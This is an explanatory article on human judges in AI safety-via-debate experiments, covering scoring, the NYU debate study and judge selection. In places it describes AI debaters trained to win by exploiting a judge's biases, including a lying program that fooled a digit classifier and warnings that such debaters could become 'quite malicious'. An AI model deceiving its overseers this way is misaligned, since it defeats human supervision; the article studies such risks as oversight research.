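# Selecting and training human judges for AI debate experiments

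## What a debate judge does and why judges became a research question

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A human judge, who knows less about the subject than either debater, then decides which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

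Debate is meant to address a problem with how AI systems are trained. Many learn from human ratings. People compare answers, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can recognize a good answer, but when a flaw is too subtle for them to see, their ratings reward it. A second system, rewarded for finding flaws, could point it out. If its criticism is misleading, the first system can reply, and the exchange can continue until the dispute narrows to a question the human judge can settle.

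The debaters learn only from the judge's verdict, and one debater's win is the other's loss. Over many games, each learns to argue in whatever way wins before that judge. The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The same training produces skilled liars if the claim fails for a particular judge. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

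Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give a short example. The judge asks where to go on vacation, and has clear tastes but knows little about the possible destinations. The first debater, Red, answers Alaska, and the second, Blue, answers Bali. A judge who likes warm places might choose Bali at once. Red objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red can't think of a reply and loses.

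The judge in this example has good reason to change their mind twice, and would have chosen wrongly by stopping after Red's objection. Irving and colleagues, who used an earlier version of it, therefore end the debate when one debater sees no remaining statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure. The judge also never hears about jet lag, the cost of the flight or the weather in January. Those arguments belong to a large tree of possible debates, and the actual debate follows one path through it. If Red is good at debating, Red's choice to rely only on the passport is evidence that the other objections would have failed too. That inference doesn't hold when the debaters are poor, however good the judge is.

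Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to study how weak a debate judge can be. They modeled the human judge as a simple program H that runs in a reasonable ("polynomial") time. Working alone on a question q, the program computes H(q) and can solve only the easy class of problems, P. If one adviser offers it an answer x to check, it can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the larger class NP. With two debaters taking turns, the form becomes ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). This means the first debater has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, the first debater has a further statement, and so on, until H outputs yes. With enough rounds, this covers PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length.

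In a debate over how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, the judge has little to do. Alice states the total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and the two repeat the process until they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime and otherwise only adds and subtracts. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. Unlike the program H, a person can misread a statement or have an opinion about the answer beforehand.

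### Questions with a known answer

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up. As Irving and Askell point out, this also means nobody can tell whether the judge's verdict was right. Experiments must therefore use questions whose answer, the ground truth, the experimenters already know. The judge must not know it, and the false answer must be plausible, because otherwise the honest debater wins for reasons unrelated to debate.

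Irving and Askell add several further requirements. The debaters should know more than the judge. A complete proof of the answer should not fit within the word limit, or one side could write it out. The judge also needs some facts to check. For example, two people who have both seen a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before a judge who never sees the coin. The debaters should not reveal that they are lying through their tone of voice or by taking longer to respond. There must also be enough questions, judges and debaters to produce statistically meaningful results. Irving and Askell concede that these requirements conflict. For instance, people who know a technical field well may have had no practice at lying about it.

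Experiments usually give the debaters an advantage through information asymmetry, which means they can read something the judge cannot. In 2018 no AI system could outthink people on most subjects, so Irving and colleagues proposed using debaters who knew more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who reasoned better. They built a prototype game in which two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue before a judge who cannot see it. The debaters may draw rectangles to point to parts of the photograph, and each may reveal a single pixel. In informal play the honest side usually won by forcing the liar into disagreements about smaller and smaller patches of the picture.

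Most later experiments used a story instead of a photograph. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read a whole science fiction story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments and short quotations. The software highlighted each genuine quotation, so the judge at least knew that those words were in the story. One round of debate could reveal, on average, no more than 1.8% of the story.

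The stories and questions came from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts that many other debate experiments have also used. To make it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, to read passages of up to 6,000 words and write questions with four options each. Five people then tried each question with 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more seconds to answer. Another three or five people answered it after reading the passage with no time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the people with 40 seconds missed it and those with no time limit got it right. By this definition, 3,360 of the 6,737 questions were hard.

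The ground truth in QuALITY is thus a majority vote among careful readers. It is good but imperfect. When Pang and colleagues gave the passages to fresh readers, a majority vote among three of them matched the official answer on 89.1% of the hard questions. Michael and colleagues kept only hard questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, and cut the four options to two, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had most often marked as the best distractor. Since the stories are obscure fiction, judges have almost no basis for choosing an answer before the debate starts. Each judge stated a credence, the probability they gave to each answer, before reading any argument, and in 91% of the debates it lay between 45% and 55%.

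A judge who has not read a story could still understand it if given the text, so this gap differs from the one between a person and an AI system that reasons better than people do. A group at New York University wanted a gap in understanding, so in *NYU code debates update postmortem* they asked people who had never programmed to judge debates about the output of computer code. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also did without a hidden text. They had a strong AI model argue about little-known developments in science and technology, and the judges were people with no expertise in those subjects. Such judges may already have opinions, so Carro and colleagues recorded what each one believed before the debate.

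Debate experiments also need a baseline, and the standard one is consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues to the judge for one answer. The experimenter assigns that answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. The judge can question the consultant, but no opponent is there to expose false claims. A judge who believes every consultant will score 50%, the same as guessing. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the comparison, doubled the consultant's word limit so that the judge got the same amount of argument per round as in a debate.

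Consultancy was designed as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which one person faces one system that may be misleading them. A person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), although a real chatbot is not instructed to be wrong half the time. Some researchers have criticized consultancy as a benchmark, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) records, but most of the human experiments still use it as one.

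### The threshold model

By 2019, researchers had a debate game and a theory of what perfect players could do in it, but they knew very little about the person who decides the winner. Irving and Askell focused their paper on that person, asking whether people are good enough judges. They suggested that the answer might determine which of two opposite effects debate has.

A strong judge can follow an argument they would never have thought of, check it for consistency and against known facts, and drop a bias once someone points it out. With such a judge, an honest debater has the advantage, and debate yields better answers than the judge could reach alone. A weak judge welcomes statements that confirm a prejudice and won't listen to an explanation of why some evidence is misleading, so the debater who finds and exploits these weaknesses wins. Irving and Askell warn that after enough training,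 the best debater for such a judge might be "quite malicious". Debate therefore amplifies the judge's strengths or weaknesses. This leads to the threshold model, in which debate works only with judges above some level of ability.

An experiment in the 2018 paper illustrates both halves of the idea, with a machine as the judge. Irving and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognize handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two programs debated before it, taking turns to choose the pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. The true digit won on 88.9% of the images. The lies that still succeeded clustered on eights and nines, with fives passed off as eights and fours as nines. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let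 debaters reveal only the inked parts of the image, so an honest debater could never point to a blank spot where an eight would have had ink. Even so, the lying program had found and exploited a specific weakness in the judge, which nobody could have identified from the judge's average score.

Irving and Askell called their model "only intuition" and named two ways it could be wrong. The region between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. They also did not know whether people are above or below the threshold, if one exists. In a 2018 talk at EA Global in London, Askell had called the same idea the positive amplification threshold, described it as a matter of "rationality and goodness", and said it was speculative.

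These doubts matter to anyone selecting or training judges. If there is one sharp threshold, choosing better people or training them a little could turn a failing panel into a working one. If there is a wide middle region, each improvement brings only a small gain. And if the threshold varies by question, passing a test on short stories is little evidence that a judge can handle chemistry.

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues worried most about human judges' belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other debater may be unable to correct it, because the rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues listed possible remedies, including majority votes, extra weight for better judges, different instructions, and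 teaching.

### The questions about judges, and "superjudges"

Irving and Askell turned such remedies into a research program. They began with how skilled people are by default. If an untrained person picked at random judged the debates, would the resulting AI system be honest? Unlike the judge, the debaters in this thought experiment are not random people, and they have had time to learn what persuades this particular judge.

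Irving and Askell next asked whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones. A filter might compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or known experts. Ideally the filter would not need the correct answer, since none will be available in real use, but experimenters need to know the answer to test whether the filter works. Irving and Askell thought it quite possible that no good filter exists, and warned that a bad one could bias the choice of judges. They also distinguished skill in judging from knowledge of a subject, and noted that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

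A third question is whether a judge's skill carries over from one domain to another. This is important because researchers have to test judges on questions with known answers, but the judges will then work on questions whose answers aren't known. There is evidence that expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but Irving and Askell hoped that the ability to weigh an argument might.

They also list ways to train judges, including practice, peer review, exercises against bias, tournaments, and argument mapping (drawing the structure of an argument as a diagram), and ask which of these works best. Other questions are which topics people judge well, whether rules on the style of debate make judging easier, and whether groups do better than individuals. On groups, they cite Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority vote turns slightly good judgment into very good judgment but makes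 the result worse when judges are more often wrong than right.

The hope of finding or training good debate judges came from forecasting research. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs, called "superforecasters", who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Practice, brief training and teamwork all improved forecasts. Irving and Askell suggested that researchers might similarly "find, train, or assemble" superjudges, and that honesty would reliably be the winning strategy in the debates they judged. They had no data on judges to support this analogy. They also noted that much of the labor in the forecasting research had gone into collecting good questions, and they expected that measuring judges would be no easier.

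Irving and Askell were more willing to intervene than most social scientists can be. A psychologist studying ordinary behavior must not coach subjects or discard poor performers, but someone building a supply of judges may do both, as long as discarding people does not introduce too much bias. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands or tens of thousands of people for millions of short tasks, which is more work than a handful of superjudges could do directly. The 2018 paper had suggested reducing the human work by training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most of the debates. The model would then reproduce whatever faults the human judges had.

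### Human debaters, and a debate that the liar won

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed starting with people as the debaters. With two human debaters and a human judge, the work becomes a social science experiment that needs no machine learning. OpenAI announced that it would hire social scientists for this work, and several of its researchers had helped organize a workshop at Stanford University.

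Experiments that use people as stand-ins for AI debaters are meant to show how judges cope with the strongest possible debaters, but people may be poor liars because they lack practice or dislike lying. An honest debater's win over a clumsy liar is weak evidence about the judge. Irving and Askell had seen how easily this could spoil the photograph game. A judge could ask both players to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. The honest player would list them quickly and a human liar would stumble, but an AI liar might not.

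They also tried a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. One debate was about whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, is probably equal to BPP, the class that it can solve in polynomial time using random choices, with a small chance of error. Each debater could point to a small piece of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia. To keep facial expressions and hesitation from influencing the judges, the debaters wrote almost the whole transcript with very little input from the one layperson in the room, and the organizers then showed it to several more. The lying debater won, and fooled even the layperson who had been present throughout. This judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who had no way of knowing what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake, though it would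 have been easy to do so.

In the next debate, a judge could comment and ask questions throughout, and a second set of judges still read the finished transcript afterward. The question was how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding inputs that make a logical circuit output true. The liar claimed that a known algorithm does it quickly, in roughly N² steps for N inputs. The honest debater argued that the time almost certainly grows exponentially. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and otherwise say anything. The judge admitted that much of the debate was "over my head" and asked the debaters to find a simple claim to focus on. Eventually the honest debater quoted Wikipedia to establish that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, and showed that the liar's numbers broke this rule. All the judges picked the honest side.

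The two debates can't show whether the judge's questions helped, because the topic changed along with the format, there was only one debate of each kind, and the satisfiability question has no proven answer. Irving and Askell themselves said that the transcript was an illustration and should not count as data. The P and BPP debate does show that a judge can go wrong without being biased or gullible, just by misreading the question. Experimenters have since used both formats. In a static debate, the judge only reads the transcript. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines an interactive debate as one in which the judge may make a statement after each round, to ask for clarification or to press one of the debaters.

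### The experiments that followed

The first follow-up also came from OpenAI. In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways evaluators without expertise could get correct answers from experts (*Writeup*). Barnes and Christiano continued the tests with human judges and human debaters (*Debate update*).

In April 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed online workers one written argument for each of two answers to a QuALITY question (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). That October, they added a round of counter-arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran interactive debates, recruiting most of their debaters and judges from a university debate team.

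AI debaters then replaced human ones. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had paid human judges evaluate debates between language models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker models in place of human judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The New York University pilots with non-programmers came after Khan and colleagues' work and hired some of the same judges.

In June 2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied debates on claims about COVID-19, on which judges already held views. In July, *Confirmation bias* examined the biases of people who oversee AI systems. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published their experiments with 507 participants, some judging alone and some in groups. The same month, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* on 369 people who judged debates about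 detective stories. In most of these debates, one side used a rhetorical trick.

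## How judges are scored and how much they differ in skill

The simplest way to score a judge is by accuracy, the share of their verdicts that match the ground truth. But accuracy treats a verdict the same whether the judge was 51% or 99% sure. The difference matters for supervision, because people relying on a wrong verdict have more reason to check it if the judge was unsure. Many experimenters therefore ask judges for a credence and score that too.

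### Scoring one judge by hand

Suppose a judge hears five debates and picks the correct answer in four of them.

| Debate | Credence in the chosen answer | Verdict | Credence in the correct answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 90% | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 70% | right | 70% | 0.18 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 60% | right | 60% | 0.32 | −0.74 |
| 4 | 95% | right | 95% | 0.005 | −0.07 |
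| 5 | 95% | wrong | 5% | 1.805 | −4.32 |
| Average | 82% | 80% right | | 0.47 | −1.16 |

The Brier score measures the distance between credences and the truth, so lower scores are better. The table uses the version in Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of political forecasters. This version is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the credence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). On a question with two answers, a judge who puts 75% on the correct one scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. The best score is 0, the worst is 2, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.5. Some researchers count only one of the two answers, which halves every figure.

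The logarithmic score is the base-2 logarithm of the judge's credence in the correct answer. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. A judge who always says 50% scores −1. The score falls without limit as the credence in the correct answer approaches zero.

The judge in the table did slightly better on the Brier score than a judge who always answers 50%, but worse on the logarithmic score. The fifth debate, in which the judge was 95% sure of the wrong answer, explains both results. If the judge had been only 70% sure, accuracy would still be 80%, but the average Brier score would fall to 0.30 and the average logarithmic score would rise to −0.64.

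This judge looks very well calibrated on average, with a mean credence of 82% and an accuracy of 80%. Expected calibration error is a stricter measure. It sorts the verdicts into bins by credence, finds the gap between average credence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. With bins ten points wide, the judge's three most confident verdicts share a bin. Their average credence is 93%, but only two of the three were right, a gap of 27 points. The other two bins hold one verdict each, with gaps of 40 and 30 points. The calibration error is therefore 0.30, which is very poor. But a bin with a single verdict can only be 0% or 100% right, so most of that error comes from having so few verdicts. Researchers usually pool many judges to get a stable figure, though one judge's overconfidence can then cancel out another's caution.

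Besides being well calibrated, a judge should be more confident when right than when wrong, a quality that *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) calls discrimination. A judge who is right 84% of the time and says "84%" after every debate is perfectly calibrated, but gives no clue which verdicts to doubt. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

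A better Brier score doesn't prove better calibration, because judges can also improve their score by learning which claims are true. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* treats the score as a measure of calibration, and reports that it improved from 0.272 to 0.231 when judges followed a debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 when they followed a consultancy. These figures appear to be on the halved scale, where always answering 50% scores 0.25. If so, the judges started out slightly worse than that baseline, became slightly better than it after a debate, and fell further below it after a consultancy.

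### Why honesty is the best policy, and when it isn't

A judge who knows the scoring method might try to game it. If the score were just the credence placed on the correct answer, a judge could raise their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. A judge who is 70% sure would expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points from reporting 70%, but 0.70 points from reporting 100%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, meaning that a judge expects a better score from reporting their actual belief than from any other report. If a judge believes an answer has probability q of being correct but reports p, the expected Brier score is 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term depends only on the belief, so the judge can change only the first, which is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction. With the logarithmic score, where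 higher is better, a judge who is 70% sure expects −0.88 from reporting 70%, −1.00 from reporting 50%, and −1.35 from reporting 95%.

In their 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic score and deducted 0.05 each time the judge chose to continue the debate. They proved that the rule remains strictly proper. The deduction is the same whatever credence the judge reports, so it gives the judge no reason to misreport it. Next to the transcript, the judge's screen showed the score that the current credences would earn if each answer were correct.

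The proof assumes that the judge wants the best average score. Michael and colleagues asked judges to aim for this, and paid them the same hourly rate however they scored. But they also ranked participants on a leaderboard, which creates different incentives for anyone who wants to come first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first beats the second only if the event doesn't happen, which the first thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting more than 90% instead, the first would win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

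Forecasters sometimes misreport their beliefs to improve their chances of winning a contest. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no competition that picks its winner without any randomness can make honesty strictly the best policy. They propose awarding the prize by a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. Ranking debate judges to hire the best ones creates the same kind of competition, so it may select judges who overstate their confidence instead of the most accurate ones.

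### The New York University experiment

The study by Michael and colleagues gives the most detail on individual judges. Its 19 participants all served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

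After pilots in the fall of 2022, the main collection ran from February to August 2023. The questions came from QuALITY. In a debate, the judge first stated an initial credence. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and took turns after that. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. After every round, the judge could ask questions, updated the credence, and decided whether to continue. Participants judged at most one question per story and learned the correct answer after each session.

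The researchers compared human debaters with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and debate with consultancy. This made four settings and 413 sessions.

| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Average score, after the length deduction | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
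| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human debaters, judges did significantly better in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), and debates were 68% as long. With GPT-4, judges' performance did not differ significantly between the two formats. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so unconvincing when arguing for the wrong answer that judges were right more often in those cases (87%) than when it argued for the correct one (74%).

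Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%, compared with the 84% observed, because QuALITY's official answers are imperfect. Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, called the result "good but not perfect" in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, and suspected that few easy gains were left on these stories after many months of intensive work. The 84% figure is specific to these questions, debaters and judges. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments on scientific and technological discoveries, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

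The scores are much less impressive than the accuracies. The average judge scored above −1, the score for saying "50%" at the start and stopping there, only in human debate. The deduction for length explains part of this, but without it the average in human debate is still only about −0.8. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% confidence in their answer would score −0.63, and the judges lost the difference through confident mistakes.

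In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they gave credences above 90%. In human debates, verdicts with a credence of at least 95% were right only 88% of the time. At that accuracy, a judge who reports 99% instead of 88% loses an average of 0.28 points, more than the deduction for five extra rounds. Below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. The leaderboard may have encouraged extreme credences, but there was no comparison group without one, so its effect is unknown.

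The comparison between settings has weaknesses. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy only in June and the AI debaters in July, and the participants changed over those months, so the later sessions had a somewhat different and more experienced group of judges. The researchers tested whether this could explain the gap between human debate and human consultancy, using a statistical model that allows for differences between judges. The gap remained statistically significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487).

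### Skill or luck?

Michael and colleagues also report that judges varied in skill. The top two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half reached at least 90% accuracy. Some judges will come out on top even if they all have the same ability, so anyone using these records to choose judges needs to compare them with what luck alone would produce.

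If every judge had the same 84% chance of being right in every debate, and the top two split their 36 debates equally, each would have about a 4% chance (0.84¹⁸) of getting all 18 right. These two were singled out because of their perfect records, so the relevant figure is the chance that any two or more judges would have such records. With 154 debates, there could have been at most eight judges with 18 each, and the chance that at least two of eight equally skilled judges would be perfect is about 4%, compared with 0.2% for two judges named in advance. This is moderate evidence that the top two were better than average. Luck probably helped them too, because even a judge at the estimated ceiling of 92.5% would get 36 in a row right only 6% of the time.

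The finding about the top half is weaker. An equal share of the 154 debates would be about eight per judge. With so few, chance alone would spread the scores of judges who were all 84% accurate with a standard deviation of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 8), or 13 percentage points. The share of these equally skilled judges who would reach 90% depends heavily on the number of debates. With eight each, a judge needs a perfect record, and about 25% would succeed. With ten each, one mistake is allowed, and about 51% would succeed. A group of equally skilled judges might therefore produce roughly the same result, with the top half at 90% or better.

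All these comparisons rest on only about two dozen wrong verdicts in the human debates, and some of those were hardly the judge's fault. The researchers classified the mistakes, often giving one mistake several causes. The honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of them, and the question itself was faulty in 13%. Judges also missed a clear argument from the honest side (38%), followed a false intuition that the dishonest side encouraged (29%), or misread the question (17%). Ending the debate too early also played a part. A judge who happened to get strong honest debaters and sound questions would therefore look more skilled than one who did not.

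The model that Michael and colleagues used to check their main result also gives an estimate of how much the judges really differed. It is a mixed-effects model, meaning that it combines effects shared by everyone with effects that vary from judge to judge. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct verdict, which can take any value and convert back into a probability between 0 and 1. For judge j in setting s:

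log-odds of a correct verdict = β₀ + β₁ₛ + u₀ⱼ + u₁ₛⱼ

Here β₀ is the baseline for human debate, and β₁ₛ is the effect of moving to setting s. The term u₀ⱼ is how far judge j's general skill is above or below average, and u₁ₛⱼ is any extra strength or weakness in setting s. The model assumes that skills follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates its variance, rather than estimating each judge's skill freely.

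The baseline log-odds were 1.8, which gives a typical judge in human debate an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^−1.8), or 86%. The variance of general skill was 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.45. A judge one standard deviation below average therefore has log-odds of about 1.35 and an accuracy near 80%, and a judge one standard deviation above has log-odds of about 2.25 and an accuracy near 90%. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the judges fall between those figures, a much narrower range than the raw records suggest. Even this range is uncertain, because the researchers estimated the variance from a handful of debates per judge and give no margin of error for it.

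If true accuracies vary as the model estimates, an employer should heavily discount a perfect record. The best guess for the true accuracy of a judge who got 18 out of 18 correct is just under 90%. For a judge who got 8 out of 8, it is about 88%.

Judges seem to have differed more in the other settings, above all in AI consultancy, where the statistical model adds a further variance of 2.8. A judge one standard deviation below average would then score 52%, barely better than guessing, and a judge one standard deviation above would score 97%. A plausible reason is that the judge has no opponent's help and must expose a lie through questioning alone, and some people may be far better at that. But the estimate comes from only 76 sessions, about four per judge, and Michael and colleagues remark only that the variation is interesting.

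### How many verdicts it takes

If good judges are right 90% of the time and weaker ones 80%, how long must a test be to tell them apart? A standard calculation allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equal judges and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of verdicts needed from each judge is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 196.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chosen risks, the middle part is the random variation in the two judges' verdicts, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. Detecting that difference takes about 200 verdicts from each judge, or 400 in all. The New York University team collected a total of 154 human debates in about seven months.

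An employer who only has to pick the better of two candidates can accept less certainty. If each candidate judges eight debates and a coin toss settles ties, the better judge will come out ahead about 70% of the time. With 50 debates each, this rises to about 92%. Having both candidates read the same transcripts also helps, because neither then benefits from easier questions or a clumsier liar. This is only possible in static debates, because in interactive ones each judge's questions change the debate.

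Scoring credences instead of verdicts may also reduce the number needed, since a credence carries more information than a verdict. In Mellers and colleagues' study, though, the two methods ranked forecasters in much the same order. The correlation between their Brier scores and the share of days they spent on the correct side of 50% was 0.89, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

### Forecasters, whose skill lasts

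A long test is worthwhile only if the skill it measures is real and lasting. The forecasting tournaments that inspired the idea of "superjudges" provide the best evidence that such skills can exist. Mellers and colleagues analyzed two years of a tournament sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, with 743 forecasters and 199 questions. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. The forecasters attempted 121 questions on average, and their mean Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who always gave every outcome equal probability.

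People could choose their questions, and someone who picked easy ones would look skilled. Mellers and colleagues therefore compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. People's scores were highly consistent from one set of questions to another, with a reliability of 0.88 on a scale where 0 means pure noise and 1 means perfect consistency. This suggests that the remaining differences between people were not just luck.

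Mellers and colleagues then took the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, when people had attempted an average of only 15. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. This is consistent with the estimate of 200 verdicts, because a short test can separate the top of a large pool from the bottom on average without showing that any particular person belongs in either group. The New York University model's figures imply that about one judge in eight would have a perfect record after 15 debates, and that the true accuracy of those judges would average about 89%, compared with 85% for the whole pool. Whether that four-point gain is worth testing about eight candidates for each one selected depends on the cost of the test.

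Not all of the lasting difference between forecasters came from personal ability. The organizers had randomly assigned some people to teams or to training in probability, and both groups did better than the rest. Each year, the organizers also moved the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams of superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these people stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, when one would expect them to slip back toward the average as their luck ran out. But working with excellent colleagues might have made them more accurate. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' results in successive years was 0.65.

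Atanasov and Himmelstein avoided the problem of teams by studying 515 people who had worked alone and answered an average of 113 questions each. They split each person's questions randomly into two halves, and scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.74, so the skill did not depend on good teammates. The correlation was higher for people's last forecasts on each question (0.83) than for their first (0.68), and Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that some people reliably put more effort into updating. The best forecasters stood out more for their discrimination than for their calibration, which was good in most of the group. For organizers with enough resources, Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend starting with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions.

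They also point out that a selective tournament makes ability look less important than it is. If a tournament admitted only people with an IQ above 140, for example, IQ would hardly predict success. The same may apply to the New York University judges, most of whom were experienced debaters, and to the screened judges in later experiments.

### Lie detectors, who barely differ

Research on lie detection suggests that people differ little in their ability to detect deception. In a typical study, participants watch strangers make statements and decide who is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many such studies in a 2008 analysis of individual differences. According to *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018), their analysis showed that accuracy depended more on the speaker than on the judge. Law and colleagues ran their own test, with speakers using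 a native and a foreign language, and found no individual differences in the ability to detect deception.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons, and found two correctional officers who were more than 80% accurate in a first assessment. He assessed them a second time because a large enough group will always contain a few people who score outstandingly by chance. The top two judges in New York would need a second assessment for the same reason.

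Judging a debate is like lie detection because one of the two debaters is always defending a false answer. The results also suggest that judges' accuracy depends heavily on who is deceiving them. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time if the consultant was human and 87% if it was GPT-4. This 27-point gap is far larger than the roughly ten points that separate a fairly good judge from a fairly weak one in the model of human debate.

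But debate judges, unlike viewers of a video, can check quotations, ask questions, and watch an opponent attack each claim. They read text, so they need not rely on a speaker's face or voice, and they revise their credences as evidence comes in, as forecasters do. This gives us reason to expect more room for skill than in lie detection, and makes it reasonable to take hope from the forecasters' record. However, the forecasters each showed their skill over a hundred or more questions, while the judges in New York averaged about eight human debates each.

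## Recruiting and screening judges

Experimenters who want a hundred verdicts from each judge need people who will keep working for weeks. Where they recruit affects both whether they can find such people and how far their results apply to anyone else.

Michael and colleagues relied mostly on debaters from their own university, who worked for months but are unlike most people who might judge debates in the future. Workers on open crowdwork platforms tend to be more like those future judges but are less likely to stay for months. On Prolific, which connects researchers with paid participants for online studies, researchers can recruit hundreds of strangers and filter them by language and approval rate, the share of a person's past submissions that other researchers accepted. Carro and colleagues required an approval rate of 95%, and Liu and colleagues required 100%. A high rate suggests that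 a worker is conscientious, but it doesn't measure how well they judge arguments.

In both studies, each person judged only one debate or consultancy. The results therefore come from several hundred people instead of 19, but neither team could have chosen judges by their track record.

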